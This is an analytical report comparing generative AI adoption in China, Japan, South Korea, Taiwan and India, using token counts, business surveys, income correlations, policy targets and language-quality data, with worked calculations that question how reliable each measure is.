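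The number of people using AI grew much more slowly, rising 2.4-fold in 2025 from about 249 million to 602 million by CNNIC's count. Tokens per user therefore rose roughly fortyfold, to about 166,000 a day, the equivalent of over 120,000 English words. Users of Chinese AI apps spend an average of about six minutes a day on them, so the chatbot answers people read can account for very little of the total. Most of it must come from software that companies run in the background and from text that models process without showing it to anyone.

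TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) explains that the count covers all model processing, not the number of users or models. News reports of the total don't break it down by provider or specify whether it includes free use, a company's use of its own models, or use by foreign customers of Chinese services. In December 2026 Xinhua reported that China was still completing its standards for metering and billing tokens, so providers may have counted them differently.

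A later figure of over 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 should be treated with more caution. It would mean use grew 3.6-fold in three months, after growing 1.4-fold in the previous three. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* took the figure from the state broadcaster, and People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated it, but neither names the body that produced it. Other state-backed publications kept using the older number. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gave "over 140 trillion" in August. *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) reports that in November a state academy's annual report on the internet still used the March figure of 140 trillion, citing the National Data Administration.

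Token use can grow that fast. Tencent told reporters that its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor had. But the token counts imply a fivefold rise in six months, while China's AI computing capacity grew only 2.8-fold in the whole year to June 2026, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's August article. More efficient models and chips could explain the difference, as could a broader definition of what is counted.

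### The American comparison

Google publishes two token counts. *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. The narrower count covers only its API, through which other companies' software uses Google's models. Pichai put this count at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

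These counts cover a month, a minute and a day, so they need converting before they can be compared:

22 billion a minute × 1,440 minutes = about 32 trillion a day

| What the count covers | Date | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| China, national total | Start of 2025 | Just over 1 |
| China, national total | End of 2025 | 100 |
| China, national total | March 2026 | 140 |
| China, national total | June 2026 | Over 500 |
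| Google, all products worldwide | May 2025 | 16 |
| Google, all products worldwide | May 2026 | 105 |
| Google, API only | July 2026 | 32 |
| Google, API only | October 2026 | 46 |

In the spring of 2026, all of China was processing about a third more tokens than Google alone. If the June figure is right, China's volume then rose to nearly five times Google's May total. Neither comparison shows whether China uses more AI than the United States. An American total would have to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many others as well as Google, and exclude usage by foreign customers, which makes up a large part of Google's total.

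Google's API count leaves out Google's own products, so comparing it with China's 140 trillion tokens would make China's use look more than four times as large as Google's. If Google's total for all products includes the API, roughly three-quarters of its tokens come from its own products. Some of those tokens are used for the summaries above search results, which many people get without asking for them.

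### Why a token is a poor unit of use

A chatbot question might take 50 tokens to ask and 300 to answer, or 350 in all. An AI agent given a programming job works in steps, and before each step it typically rereads everything it has gathered so far. Suppose it starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 20 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens at each step, 500 of which it writes itself:

Tokens read: 20 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 480,000

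Tokens written: 20 × 500 = 10,000

The job uses 490,000 tokens, the same number as 1,400 chatbot questions. Three-quarters of them come from rereading material that the agent added in earlier steps. Halving the number of steps would cut the total to 145,000, so a better agent that finishes the same job sooner would make AI use appear to fall. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, also raise the count, even for a single question.

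Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the Chinese venture capital firm Qiming, told Xinhua that coding and agents use tokens on a much larger scale than the chat applications of the past few years. China's token count could therefore have grown a hundredfold while useful work grew far less. Similarly, an analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* said that making a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than writing an article.

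Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If one model turns a 1,000-character Chinese contract into 600 tokens and another turns it into 1,200, a company that switches from the first to the second will double its token use while processing the same contracts. Adding up tokens from many models therefore mixes different units.

Low prices in China also encourage heavy use. An executive at the Chinese developer MiniMax told the state broadcaster that the company charges 2.1 yuan (about 30 US cents) per million tokens read and 8.4 yuan per million written, less than a tenth of the price of some foreign models (Yicai, *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800% 部分大模型词元价格降至国外十分之一*, 2026). Some local governments lower the price further for small businesses by giving them token vouchers, Xinhua reported in December.

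The claim that China leads the world comes from a separate set of token figures. Securities Daily's *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (2026) bases it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, and American models 13.94 trillion. It counts this as China's 31st weekly lead in a row, which is consistent with Xinhua's count of 13 weeks on OpenRouter in late July.

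OpenRouter's data are good evidence that cost-conscious developers like Chinese models, but they don't measure adoption in China. OpenRouter sorts tokens by where the model was made, so a programmer in Texas who uses DeepSeek adds to the Chinese total. The marketplace also handles only a small part of the world's AI use. Its American models processed about 2 trillion tokens a day that week, less than a twentieth of what Google's API alone was handling in October. The Chinese total also jumped by 49% in a single week, which looks more like a few large customers changing models than a change in how much a country uses AI.

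### Spending on AI

Spending has one advantage over tokens as a measure of AI use, because companies seldom keep paying for something they don't use. But it has the opposite bias, because Chinese models are so cheap that a Chinese firm can use as much AI as an American one and spend far less. A firm that runs DeepSeek's free model on its own servers may spend nothing on AI software or cloud services, and its costs will appear as hardware and wages.

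There don't appear to be public figures for business spending on AI software and cloud services that use one definition for all five economies and the United States. Cloud companies' accounts don't provide this comparison either. Google's cloud revenue, for example, rose 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that figure is worldwide and includes ordinary storage and computing.

PwC's report on China, *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), gives the highest figure for AI spending there. The median Chinese company in PwC's survey of 1,217 companies worldwide spent 10% of its revenue on AI in 2025. The median was 5% among the survey's "AI leaders", the fifth of companies that gained most from AI, and 2% among the rest.

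Ten per cent can't be typical of Chinese business. If half of China's half a million larger industrial firms, which each sell at least 20 million yuan a year, spent that share of revenue on AI, it would cost each of them at least 2 million yuan:

250,000 × 2 million yuan = 500 billion yuan

IDC's forecast implies that Chinese industrial firms spent only about 34 billion yuan on AI in 2025, a fifteenth of that minimum. PwC counts more kinds of cost, including staff and training, but these are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. PwC most likely surveyed companies that spend unusually heavily on AI, or executives who overestimated their companies' spending.

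IDC's figure better represents ordinary factories. Divided among the roughly 122 million manufacturing workers implied by the robot data, it comes to about 280 yuan ($40) per worker per year, enough for about two months of a typical $20-a-month chatbot subscription.

For the other economies, the closest substitutes are Anthropic's index of Claude use and the number of paid ChatGPT subscriptions. South Korea does well on both, which suggests that its people use AI intensively as well as widely. India's very low score on the index suggests that it has many light users. But both measures cover individuals as well as firms, and neither would include a Korean company that builds its own system.

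### From trials to routine use

Chinese companies seem to be moving beyond AI trials. In September 2026 the consultancy Deloitte China and a University of Hong Kong research centre published a survey of 205 executives in China. The share of companies still exploring or piloting AI had fallen from 37% to 25% in a year, while the share using it in live business operations had risen from 56% to 64%, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026).

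If Deloitte surveyed a similar number of people the year before, chance could explain the eight-point rise even if the samples were random, but it probably couldn't explain the 12-point fall in pilots. Most respondents were strategic decision-makers, so the reported levels are probably higher than those for Chinese companies in general, as in other surveys of executives.

PwC reaches a gloomier conclusion about scaling. It writes that in China "pilots are easy, while scaling and full implementation are hard". Its own data make this look much less like a Chinese problem:

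| PwC survey, published in 2026 | China | AI leaders | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fitness score, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Took part in an AI pilot | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Months before a pilot produced value | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| AI at scale in marketing and sales | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| AI at scale in supply chains | 40% | 42% | 23% |
| Reviews at least monthly which projects to scale up | 43% | 50% | 34% |
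| Most advanced AI runs and improves itself | 7% | 15% | 8% |

Chinese companies trail the leaders in reviewing which projects to scale up, but they are ahead of ordinary companies elsewhere. They are also twice as likely as those companies to have scaled AI in marketing and sales. PwC compares China mainly with the most successful fifth of the world's companies, and almost any country would show weaknesses on that test. Chinese companies fall behind ordinary companies in only two rows of the table, both by small margins. Their pilots take 0.1 months longer to produce value, and the share of companies with AI that runs and improves itself is one percentage point lower.

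PwC bases its "AI fitness" score on senior executives' answers about 60 management and investment practices. The score is closer to a measure of readiness than of use, because a company can score well for having a plan, a budget and a committee. Executives may also rate their own company generously. PwC doesn't give the number of Chinese companies in the survey, so the 0.1-point lead over the leaders is best read as a tie.

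Companies in other countries also struggle to change how they work. PwC found that American companies have difficulty gaining from reorganisation, that German ones lag well behind the leaders in transforming their business models, and that Indian ones have made only modest progress in fundamentally changing their organisations. Indian companies come closest to the leaders on investment and are weakest on data and technology.

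### What Chinese firms gain

In Deloitte's survey, 49% of executives said that returns on AI had fallen short of expectations. Companies mostly expected a return of 10% to 25%, but more often got less than 10%. A company that expected 20% and got 8% would still have gained, so the result may reflect inflated hopes as much as poor technology.

Deloitte found that 60% of these companies had no systematic way to measure the value of AI. In PwC's survey, by contrast, 62% of Chinese companies systematically tracked AI's effect on the business, compared with 70% of leaders and 40% of other companies. The surveys' wording differs, but PwC's respondents again look more advanced, or more confident, than Deloitte's.

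Deloitte's Pascal Hua blames the weak returns on companies that add AI to their existing processes without changing them. For example, an insurer might use a chatbot to draft letters in two minutes instead of ten, but customers won't notice if a manager still takes three days to approve each letter. Hua's explanation is plausible, though Deloitte sells advice on redesigning such processes.

An earlier survey by the consultancy Accenture, reported in Fan (2025), *All-in on AI increasingly a biz decision*, found an even wider gap between use and results. Of more than 160 Chinese companies in seven sectors, 46% used generative AI at scale, but only 9% were achieving significant improvements in productivity, revenue and profitability. Even if all of that 9% used AI at scale, four in five of the companies doing so had no such results.

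The 9% figure depends heavily on how strict the test is. In PwC's survey, 65% of Chinese companies said AI had improved employee productivity to a large or very large extent, the same share as among the leaders and well above the 41% of other companies. Accenture's test appears to have required gains in revenue and profit as well. The surveys are also about a year apart, but a year of improvement in AI is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9% and 65%.

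Large gains are rare worldwide. The top fifth of companies in PwC's survey captured 74% of all the financial gains from AI, which leaves 26% for the remaining four-fifths. The average company in the top group therefore gained about 11 times as much as the average company outside it:

(74 ÷ 20) ÷ (26 ÷ 80) = 11.4

PwC argues that better preparation produces better returns. The fifth of companies with the highest fitness scores had 7.2 times the AI-driven performance of the rest. But executives supplied both the scores and the performance estimates, so an optimistic executive would raise both. Profitable companies can also afford better data systems and training. Chinese companies score as highly on fitness as the leaders, yet in Deloitte's survey, returns of less than 10% were common and half the executives were disappointed. The samples differ, so this doesn't disprove PwC's argument, but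 it is a reason to doubt that a high score guarantees a high return.

### Productivity in Japan and South Korea

Japanese firms report a similar pattern to Chinese ones. In the Finance Ministry's interviews, most firms using AI had saved time, but only 6% had raised their sales (less than 5% of all firms interviewed). That is lower than Accenture's 9% for China, even though the Japanese question was about sales alone. Firms that mainly use AI to write text and look things up are likely to save time first, and any effect on sales may take years.

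The South Korean evidence comes from a 2025 Bank of Korea survey of workers, in which Kim and colleagues found that generative AI had cut working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. They estimated the potential productivity gain at about 1%. This gain is only potential because workers who finish a task early may not use the saved time to produce more. The estimate also relies on workers judging how long a task would have taken without AI, which is hard to do accurately.

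A 1% gain is small compared with a work adoption rate of 51.8%, but a 1% rise in South Korea's output would be worth roughly $19 billion a year. Taiwan and India don't appear to have comparable national estimates.

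## Why the economies differ

Richer countries generally use more AI, but income can't explain all the differences among the five economies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have almost the same income per person, yet in early 2025 Japan's AI User Share was more than nine percentage points below the other two.

### Income

Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and AI User Share. To calculate one, a researcher ranks the economies by income, ranks them again by AI use, and compares each economy's two positions. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n economies with no ties, the formula is:

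rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Among the five economies alone, Japan came first by income but third by AI use, and Taiwan came third by income but first by AI use. The other three held the same position in both lists. The squared differences are 4 for Japan and 4 for Taiwan:

1 − 6 × 8 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.6

Part of the 0.83 probably comes from how Microsoft builds its estimate. Its device factor rises with PC ownership, which is higher in rich countries. A rich country therefore gets a higher AI User Share even if its Windows users visit chatbots no more often than those elsewhere. But the link also appears in data on the chatbot Claude, which don't depend on counting PCs. Anthropic found that 1% more income per person was associated with 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that income still explained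 the uneven use of Claude well.

A simpler test uses the appendix to Misra and colleagues' paper to compare each economy with others whose incomes are within 10% of its own. The medians below exclude economies for which Microsoft used a regional average.

| Economy | Income per person | AI User Share, early 2025 | Median for similar incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $33,767 | 16.7% | 25.9% |
| South Korea | $33,121 | 25.9% | 24.6% |
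| Taiwan | $32,442 | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| China | $12,614 | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| India | $2,481 | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| United States | $82,769 | 26.3% | 45.3% |

AI adoption in South Korea and Taiwan was about what their incomes would predict, while Japan's was far lower and India's far higher. The medians for India's and America's comparison groups are rough because India's group has only four members (Bangladesh, Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire and Nicaragua) and America's only three (Norway, Qatar and Singapore). South Korea has since moved ahead of most of its group. Microsoft put its adoption at 30.7% in the second half of 2025, compared with 27.8% in the Czech Republic and 26.2% in Saudi Arabia.

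China looks average only because Microsoft misses so many Chinese users. If Microsoft's estimate for China were the same fraction of the survey rate as its estimate for the United States, it would be about 27%, well above the estimate for every other economy in China's income group.

India has more AI users than its income predicts, but about the predicted amount of Claude use. Its income per person is 3% of the American level, and Anthropic's relationship between income and Claude use predicts about a twelfth as much use per working-age person as in the United States. The actual figure was about a thirteenth, based on the index of 0.27 in Anthropic's *Economic Index*. South Korea's income predicts about half as much Claude use per person as in the United States, and it used slightly more.

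### Jobs and industries

Income may matter partly because rich countries have more office jobs, where chatbots are most useful. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring exposure, or how far current AI could speed up or take over people's work.

The scores for each occupation come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Its researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues then averaged the scores for 40 groups of occupations in each of 141 countries, weighting each group by its number of workers:

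national exposure = sum of (workers in occupation × exposure score) ÷ all workers

If office jobs score 0.45 and all other jobs 0.20, a country where 30% of workers have office jobs has an exposure of 0.275, and one where 60% do has an exposure of 0.35. The actual scores were 0.323 for the United States, 0.316 for Japan and 0.217 for India. The study has no estimates for China, South Korea or Taiwan.

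Exposure alone accounted for 61% of the variation between countries in Microsoft's rates for early 2026 and 77% of the variation in Claude use. But it added almost nothing once Murugan and colleagues controlled for each country's income and share of white-collar workers, so it mostly measures how common office jobs are. Those two factors accounted for 67.0% of the variation in Microsoft's rates, and adding exposure raised this only to 67.1%.

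In the Microsoft data, each additional 0.01 of exposure was associated with about two more percentage points of AI use. On that trend, Japan would have been about 1.4 points behind the United States, but it was 8.8 points behind. Poland and Italy had almost the same exposure as Japan, but their rates were 31.0% and 30.2%, compared with Japan's 22.5%. India would have been almost 22 points behind the United States but was only 14 behind. In both tests, AI use was well below the expected rate in Japan and above it in India.

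A large manufacturing sector should lower an economy's adoption rate a little, because factories use less generative AI than offices do. In the American business survey, about 12% of manufacturers used AI, compared with 33% of professional service firms. If 20% of an economy's firms were manufacturers instead of law firms and consultancies, its rate would be about four points lower:

0.20 × (33% − 12%) = 4.2 points

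Manufacturing makes up about a third of Taiwan's economy and a quarter of South Korea's, yet both match or beat the United States in Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption. Japan's manufacturing share is smaller than South Korea's, so industry mix can't be the main reason for its low adoption rate.

### Ding's implementation gap

The best-known argument that China will be slow to adopt AI concerns its institutions. Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy. Ding thinks spreading it matters more for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which can change many industries but only if each of them adapts to it.

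Ding's main historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his account, it overtook Britain and Germany by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost every industry, without dominating inventions in electricity and chemicals. A country that built the best AI models but used them in only a few companies would miss most of the economic gain.

Ding doubted China's ability to spread AI because of its record with earlier information technology. Chinese firms had been slow to adopt it, and China ranked 83rd in a United Nations index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding blamed China's lower rate partly on censorship and on rules about where companies may store data, which made foreign cloud services hard for small businesses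 to use. State-owned companies also hesitated to hand their data to outside providers.

AI regulation was another obstacle. China's draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data were true, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. The government later relaxed some of these rules, but Ding expected that its desire to control what models produce would keep slowing their spread.

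Finally, Ding argued that ordinary Chinese companies lacked people who could apply AI. China had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and many of its universities lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience. Links between research and business were also weak. From 2015 to 2019, American universities and companies co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as Chinese ones did.

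### What has changed since 2024

Those who think China is closing the gap point to cheap models, government support and the country's huge manufacturing base. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a cautious state-owned company can install DeepSeek's on its own servers instead of sending its data to an outside provider. This removes one of the obstacles Ding described. The manufacturing base gives suppliers many similar customers, so a developer who builds an inspection system for one phone factory can sell it to dozens more.

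DeepSeek's chatbot is also free. Microsoft says the free chatbot and DeepSeek's open licence lowered the barriers to AI, and estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market in 2025. That share is almost certainly too high if Microsoft calculated it from its usual list of services, which leaves out Doubao. But Doubao is free as well, so the figure still supports the point about price.

The growth from 249 million users in December 2024 to over 700 million in mid-2026 doesn't refute Ding. He accepted that China spreads some consumer technology very quickly, with mobile payments as his example, and a free chatbot is a similar product. The crux is what happens in ordinary companies, where the evidence is less clear:

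| Ding's evidence | Later evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies did not really use large models (2023) | Over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI of some kind (mid-2026) | Probably a large rise, but no figure for small firms |
| Under a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun projects to run their business on data (2020) | 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades (December 2025) | Unclear, because the firms and the tests differ |
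| Slow uptake of industrial robots | 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, up 17% in a year (2024) | Rising fast, but still about half the American density |

Ding's other figures predate ChatGPT, so they are too old to settle the question for 2026. The cloud comparison dates from 2018 and the joint papers from before 2020. Cloud adoption may also be a poorer guide now, because employees can use a chatbot on their phones even if their company hasn't moved to the cloud. The shortage of skilled people probably still matters, because a company that downloads a free model needs someone to connect the model to its machines and records. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, AI deployment also remained concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, as Ding's argument would predict.

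Ding wrote that the gap was not unique to China, and the surveys of executives support this. Chinese companies in PwC's survey were ahead of ordinary companies elsewhere in scaling up AI, although PwC's sample was probably unusually advanced. There is therefore better evidence for a weaker version of Ding's claim, that AI spreads slowly among China's smaller firms, than for the claim that China is worse at this than other countries.

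### AI Plus and its targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus programme in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The programme aims for the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

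The targets don't define the rate they set. It could refer to people, companies or devices, and it could include everyone who owns a product with an AI feature or only those who use the feature. A person who asks Doubao one question in six months and a factory that uses AI agents to control its machines could both count.

The current level depends on what is counted. In December 2025, about 249 million people, or 18% of the population, used an AI assistant built into a phone or similar device. The share using any generative AI was 42.8%, and it was over half by mid-2026. If the target refers to devices that people own, officials could meet it without any change in what people do. In a town with 1,000 phones, where residents replace 250 a year and every new model has an AI assistant, 75% of the phones would have one after three years, even if nobody had used it.

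In China, local governments carry out most of the national AI policy. Provinces and cities write their own plans based on the national document, then subsidise computing, choose model factories and invest in suppliers, as Liuzhou did with UBTECH. Some also give small businesses vouchers for AI tokens. This approach can spread AI faster than a national agency could, because city officials know which local factories have the money and staff to try it. It also encourages many cities to support the same fashionable products, whether or not local firms need them.

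Targets of this kind give officials a reason to report high numbers, because meeting them can help their careers. China has had this problem with more important statistics. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. Adoption figures are easier to inflate, because officials can stretch the definition of AI use instead of inventing data. Suppose 200 of a city's 1,000 factories use AI and another 500 have digital production systems without it. If officials count those systems as "intelligent applications", the city's reported adoption rate rises from 20% to 70% and meets the target.

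Subsidies can also create real but shallow adoption. A workshop that claims a token voucher, tries a chatbot for a week and then stops using it would still count as an adopter in an annual survey. None of this proves that officials have inflated China's figures, and QuestMobile's app data broadly support the official count of users. Company adoption rates have no such independent check, so the risk is greater there.

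AI Plus can't have caused the surge in 2025, because most of that year's new users, and IDC's 47.5% figure for industrial firms, date from before the State Council published the programme. The government had first announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024, so earlier local support may have helped, but DeepSeek's release fits the timing much better.

### Better models in Korean and Japanese

Microsoft argues that AI use grew quickly in South Korea and Japan because models became much better at Korean and Japanese. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, according to Microsoft. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% for GPT-4o, while the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that GPT-5 did better in Japanese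 (87%) than in English (85%) on a harder version of the test.

These are large improvements, and a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes in Korean is of little use to most Koreans. But the timing doesn't fit well. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers and says it was released to all users in April 2025. Its later report dates GPT-4o's Japanese results to August 2024, and OpenAI had offered the model to free users, with limits, since May 2024. The new feature in the spring of 2025 was GPT-4o's image generator, which Koreans used to turn photos into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

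South Korea's growth also began too early for some of the other explanations. Microsoft puts it at 81% between October 2024 and the second half of 2025. If this refers to the AI User Share, the rate was about 17% in October 2024:

30.7% ÷ 1.81 = 17%

South Korea's average adoption rate for the first half of 2025 was 25.9%, so about nine points of the 14-point rise came before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and before the government measures that Microsoft credits, which date from July to November 2025. Those measures include a national AI strategy committee and plans for more AI-focused science high schools, neither of which would get many people using a chatbot within months. The AI Basic Act, which Microsoft also lists, took effect only in January 2026.

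The viral images fit the first part of the rise better. Making them took no technical skill, and Microsoft says the craze brought in millions of first-time users. But it can't directly explain why the rate rose by another 6.4 points in early 2026, almost a year later. Microsoft suggests that many people kept using AI after the trend faded, but gives no figure.

English speakers had fluent chatbots from the start, so growth in English-speaking countries gives a rough idea of what would have happened without better Korean and Japanese:

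| Economy | First half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% |
| Taiwan | 26.4% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 20% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |

Japan gained the same number of points as the United Kingdom. Its relative growth was about twice as fast, so an effect of language is possible, but relative growth is easier from a low starting point. South Korea gained about twice as many points as any other economy in the table. Many of the same AI models also got better at Japanese over the same period, so better language skills alone can't explain why South Korea gained so much more.

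A broader study found that language affects AI use, but it doesn't settle why these five economies differ. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared countries whose main language has very little text online with all other countries. After adjusting for income, internet access, electricity and age, they estimated that usage in the first group would be 21% higher without the language disadvantage, with a margin from 4% to 38%. None of the five economies is in that group. The study classes Japanese and Mandarin as high-resource languages and Korean and Hindi as mid-resource ones. South Korea is nevertheless ahead of Japan in AI use, so the amount of text online can't alone determine how much people use AI.

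Labour shortages are a more plausible cause of growth in AI use among firms than among consumers. Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s, and most AI users in the Finance Ministry's interviews had saved time. But a shortage that has built up over 30 years can't by itself explain a jump within a few months, though it may have given companies a reason to adopt AI once the tools worked well enough. South Korea's shortage is newer, so if labour shortages were the main cause, adoption should have risen first in Japan.

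### Japan's low start

Japan was already behind before the recent growth. In a spring 2024 survey by Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cited by Ding, 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT daily, compared with 7% of Americans.

Japan's reliance on small firms can explain part of its gap in AI use with the United States, but not its gap with South Korea. Small firms employ some 70% of Japanese workers and use less AI than large ones. In Teikoku Databank's survey, the share using AI was 34 points lower among the smallest firms than among the largest. With that difference, moving a tenth of all workers from the smallest firms to the largest would raise the share employed by an AI-using firm by only about 3.4 points. In South Korea, small firms employ an even larger share of workers, yet AI use is much higher.

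The way Japanese companies organise technical work is a better explanation. The IPA, a government-backed technology agency, estimated that 72% of Japan's IT specialists worked for IT suppliers in 2015, compared with 35% in the United States. A typical Japanese manufacturer or retailer therefore has few employees who can test a new tool, and must pay a supplier to do it. A chatbot requires less of this expertise than a custom system, but someone still has to decide which data employees may paste into it.

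Japanese employers also seem to be more cautious. In the communications ministry's survey, Japanese respondents were less likely than Americans to say their company had a policy of using generative AI. Without such a policy, an employee who worries about leaking customer data has good reason to avoid AI. The caution doesn't seem to come from a general Japanese dislike of the technology, since nearly all the teenagers in the ministry's survey of individuals had used it. The sample was unrepresentative, but if national culture or the language were the main barrier, teenagers should have been affected too.

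These causes also fit the recent growth. The share of companies with a policy of using AI rose by 19 percentage points in a year, and companies can change a policy much faster than they can hire specialists or merge with a larger firm.

### Taiwan's chipmakers and small firms

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but this does little to raise its adoption rate directly. TSMC, the largest chipmaker, has over 80,000 employees, while Taiwan has about 11.6 million workers. Even if every TSMC employee started using AI, the share of Taiwan's workers using it would rise by less than one percentage point.

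The chip industry could still raise AI use indirectly by bringing in money, training engineers and keeping AI in the news and in conversation. But Taiwan's AI use in early 2025 was only about two points above the median for economies with similar incomes, which suggests that any effect was small. The chip boom may even make Taiwan look worse in future comparisons. If exports raise income per person but offices and shops use AI no more than before, Taiwan's adoption will fall below the rate that its income predicts.

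Small firms employ most Taiwanese workers, and they probably account for much of the gap Chong reports between workers who are keen on AI and companies that have no strategy for it. A small machine shop may have nobody who can connect AI to its orders and machines, while TSMC can employ teams to do this. But the same gap would appear in any economy with many small firms. Without a survey of Taiwanese businesses, nobody can tell whether it is wider in Taiwan than in Japan or South Korea.

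### India's technology workers and everyone else

India's technology industry employs nearly six million people, about 1% of the country's workers, but they have an outsized effect on some measures of AI use. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025) reports that countries with low adoption tend to use Claude more for coding, which makes up over half of its use in India. Without coding, India's usage index would fall from 0.27 to less than 0.14. If coding makes up about a third of use in the United States, as it does worldwide, the American index would fall from 3.62 to about 2.4. It would then be at least 17 times India's, up from 13 times with coding included.

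Most Indians do work for which a chatbot is less useful. Murugan and colleagues put office and knowledge work at 14% of employment in India, compared with 61% in the United States, while farming accounts for 35% in India and 0.4% in the United States. Because India's workforce is so large, that 14% is more than 80 million people, not far below the American total. This helps explain why India has so many AI users but a low adoption rate.

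Microsoft's estimate implies that India has over 170 million users, though, about twice its number of office workers. Many of the rest are probably students. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from April to September 2024. Schoolwork was the most common main use in two-thirds of countries and was more common in poorer ones. The study excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so the results describe regular users.

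Internet access explains part of India's low rate, but less than half. In early 2025 India was 12.0 points behind the United States in Microsoft's estimates. Adjusting both rates for internet access narrows the gap to 7.9 points:

28.0% − 20.1% = 7.9 points

Internet access therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, and probably less. Indians who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online, so they would be less likely to start using AI as soon as they got a connection.

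Language may also be a barrier for many Indians. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in Asia and Africa used English with the chatbot they studied far more than the number of English speakers would suggest, especially where models handled the local language badly. Only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English in the 2011 census. Models have improved a great deal in Hindi and other Indian languages since 2024, but a farmer who reads little in any language would need a chatbot that works well by voice.
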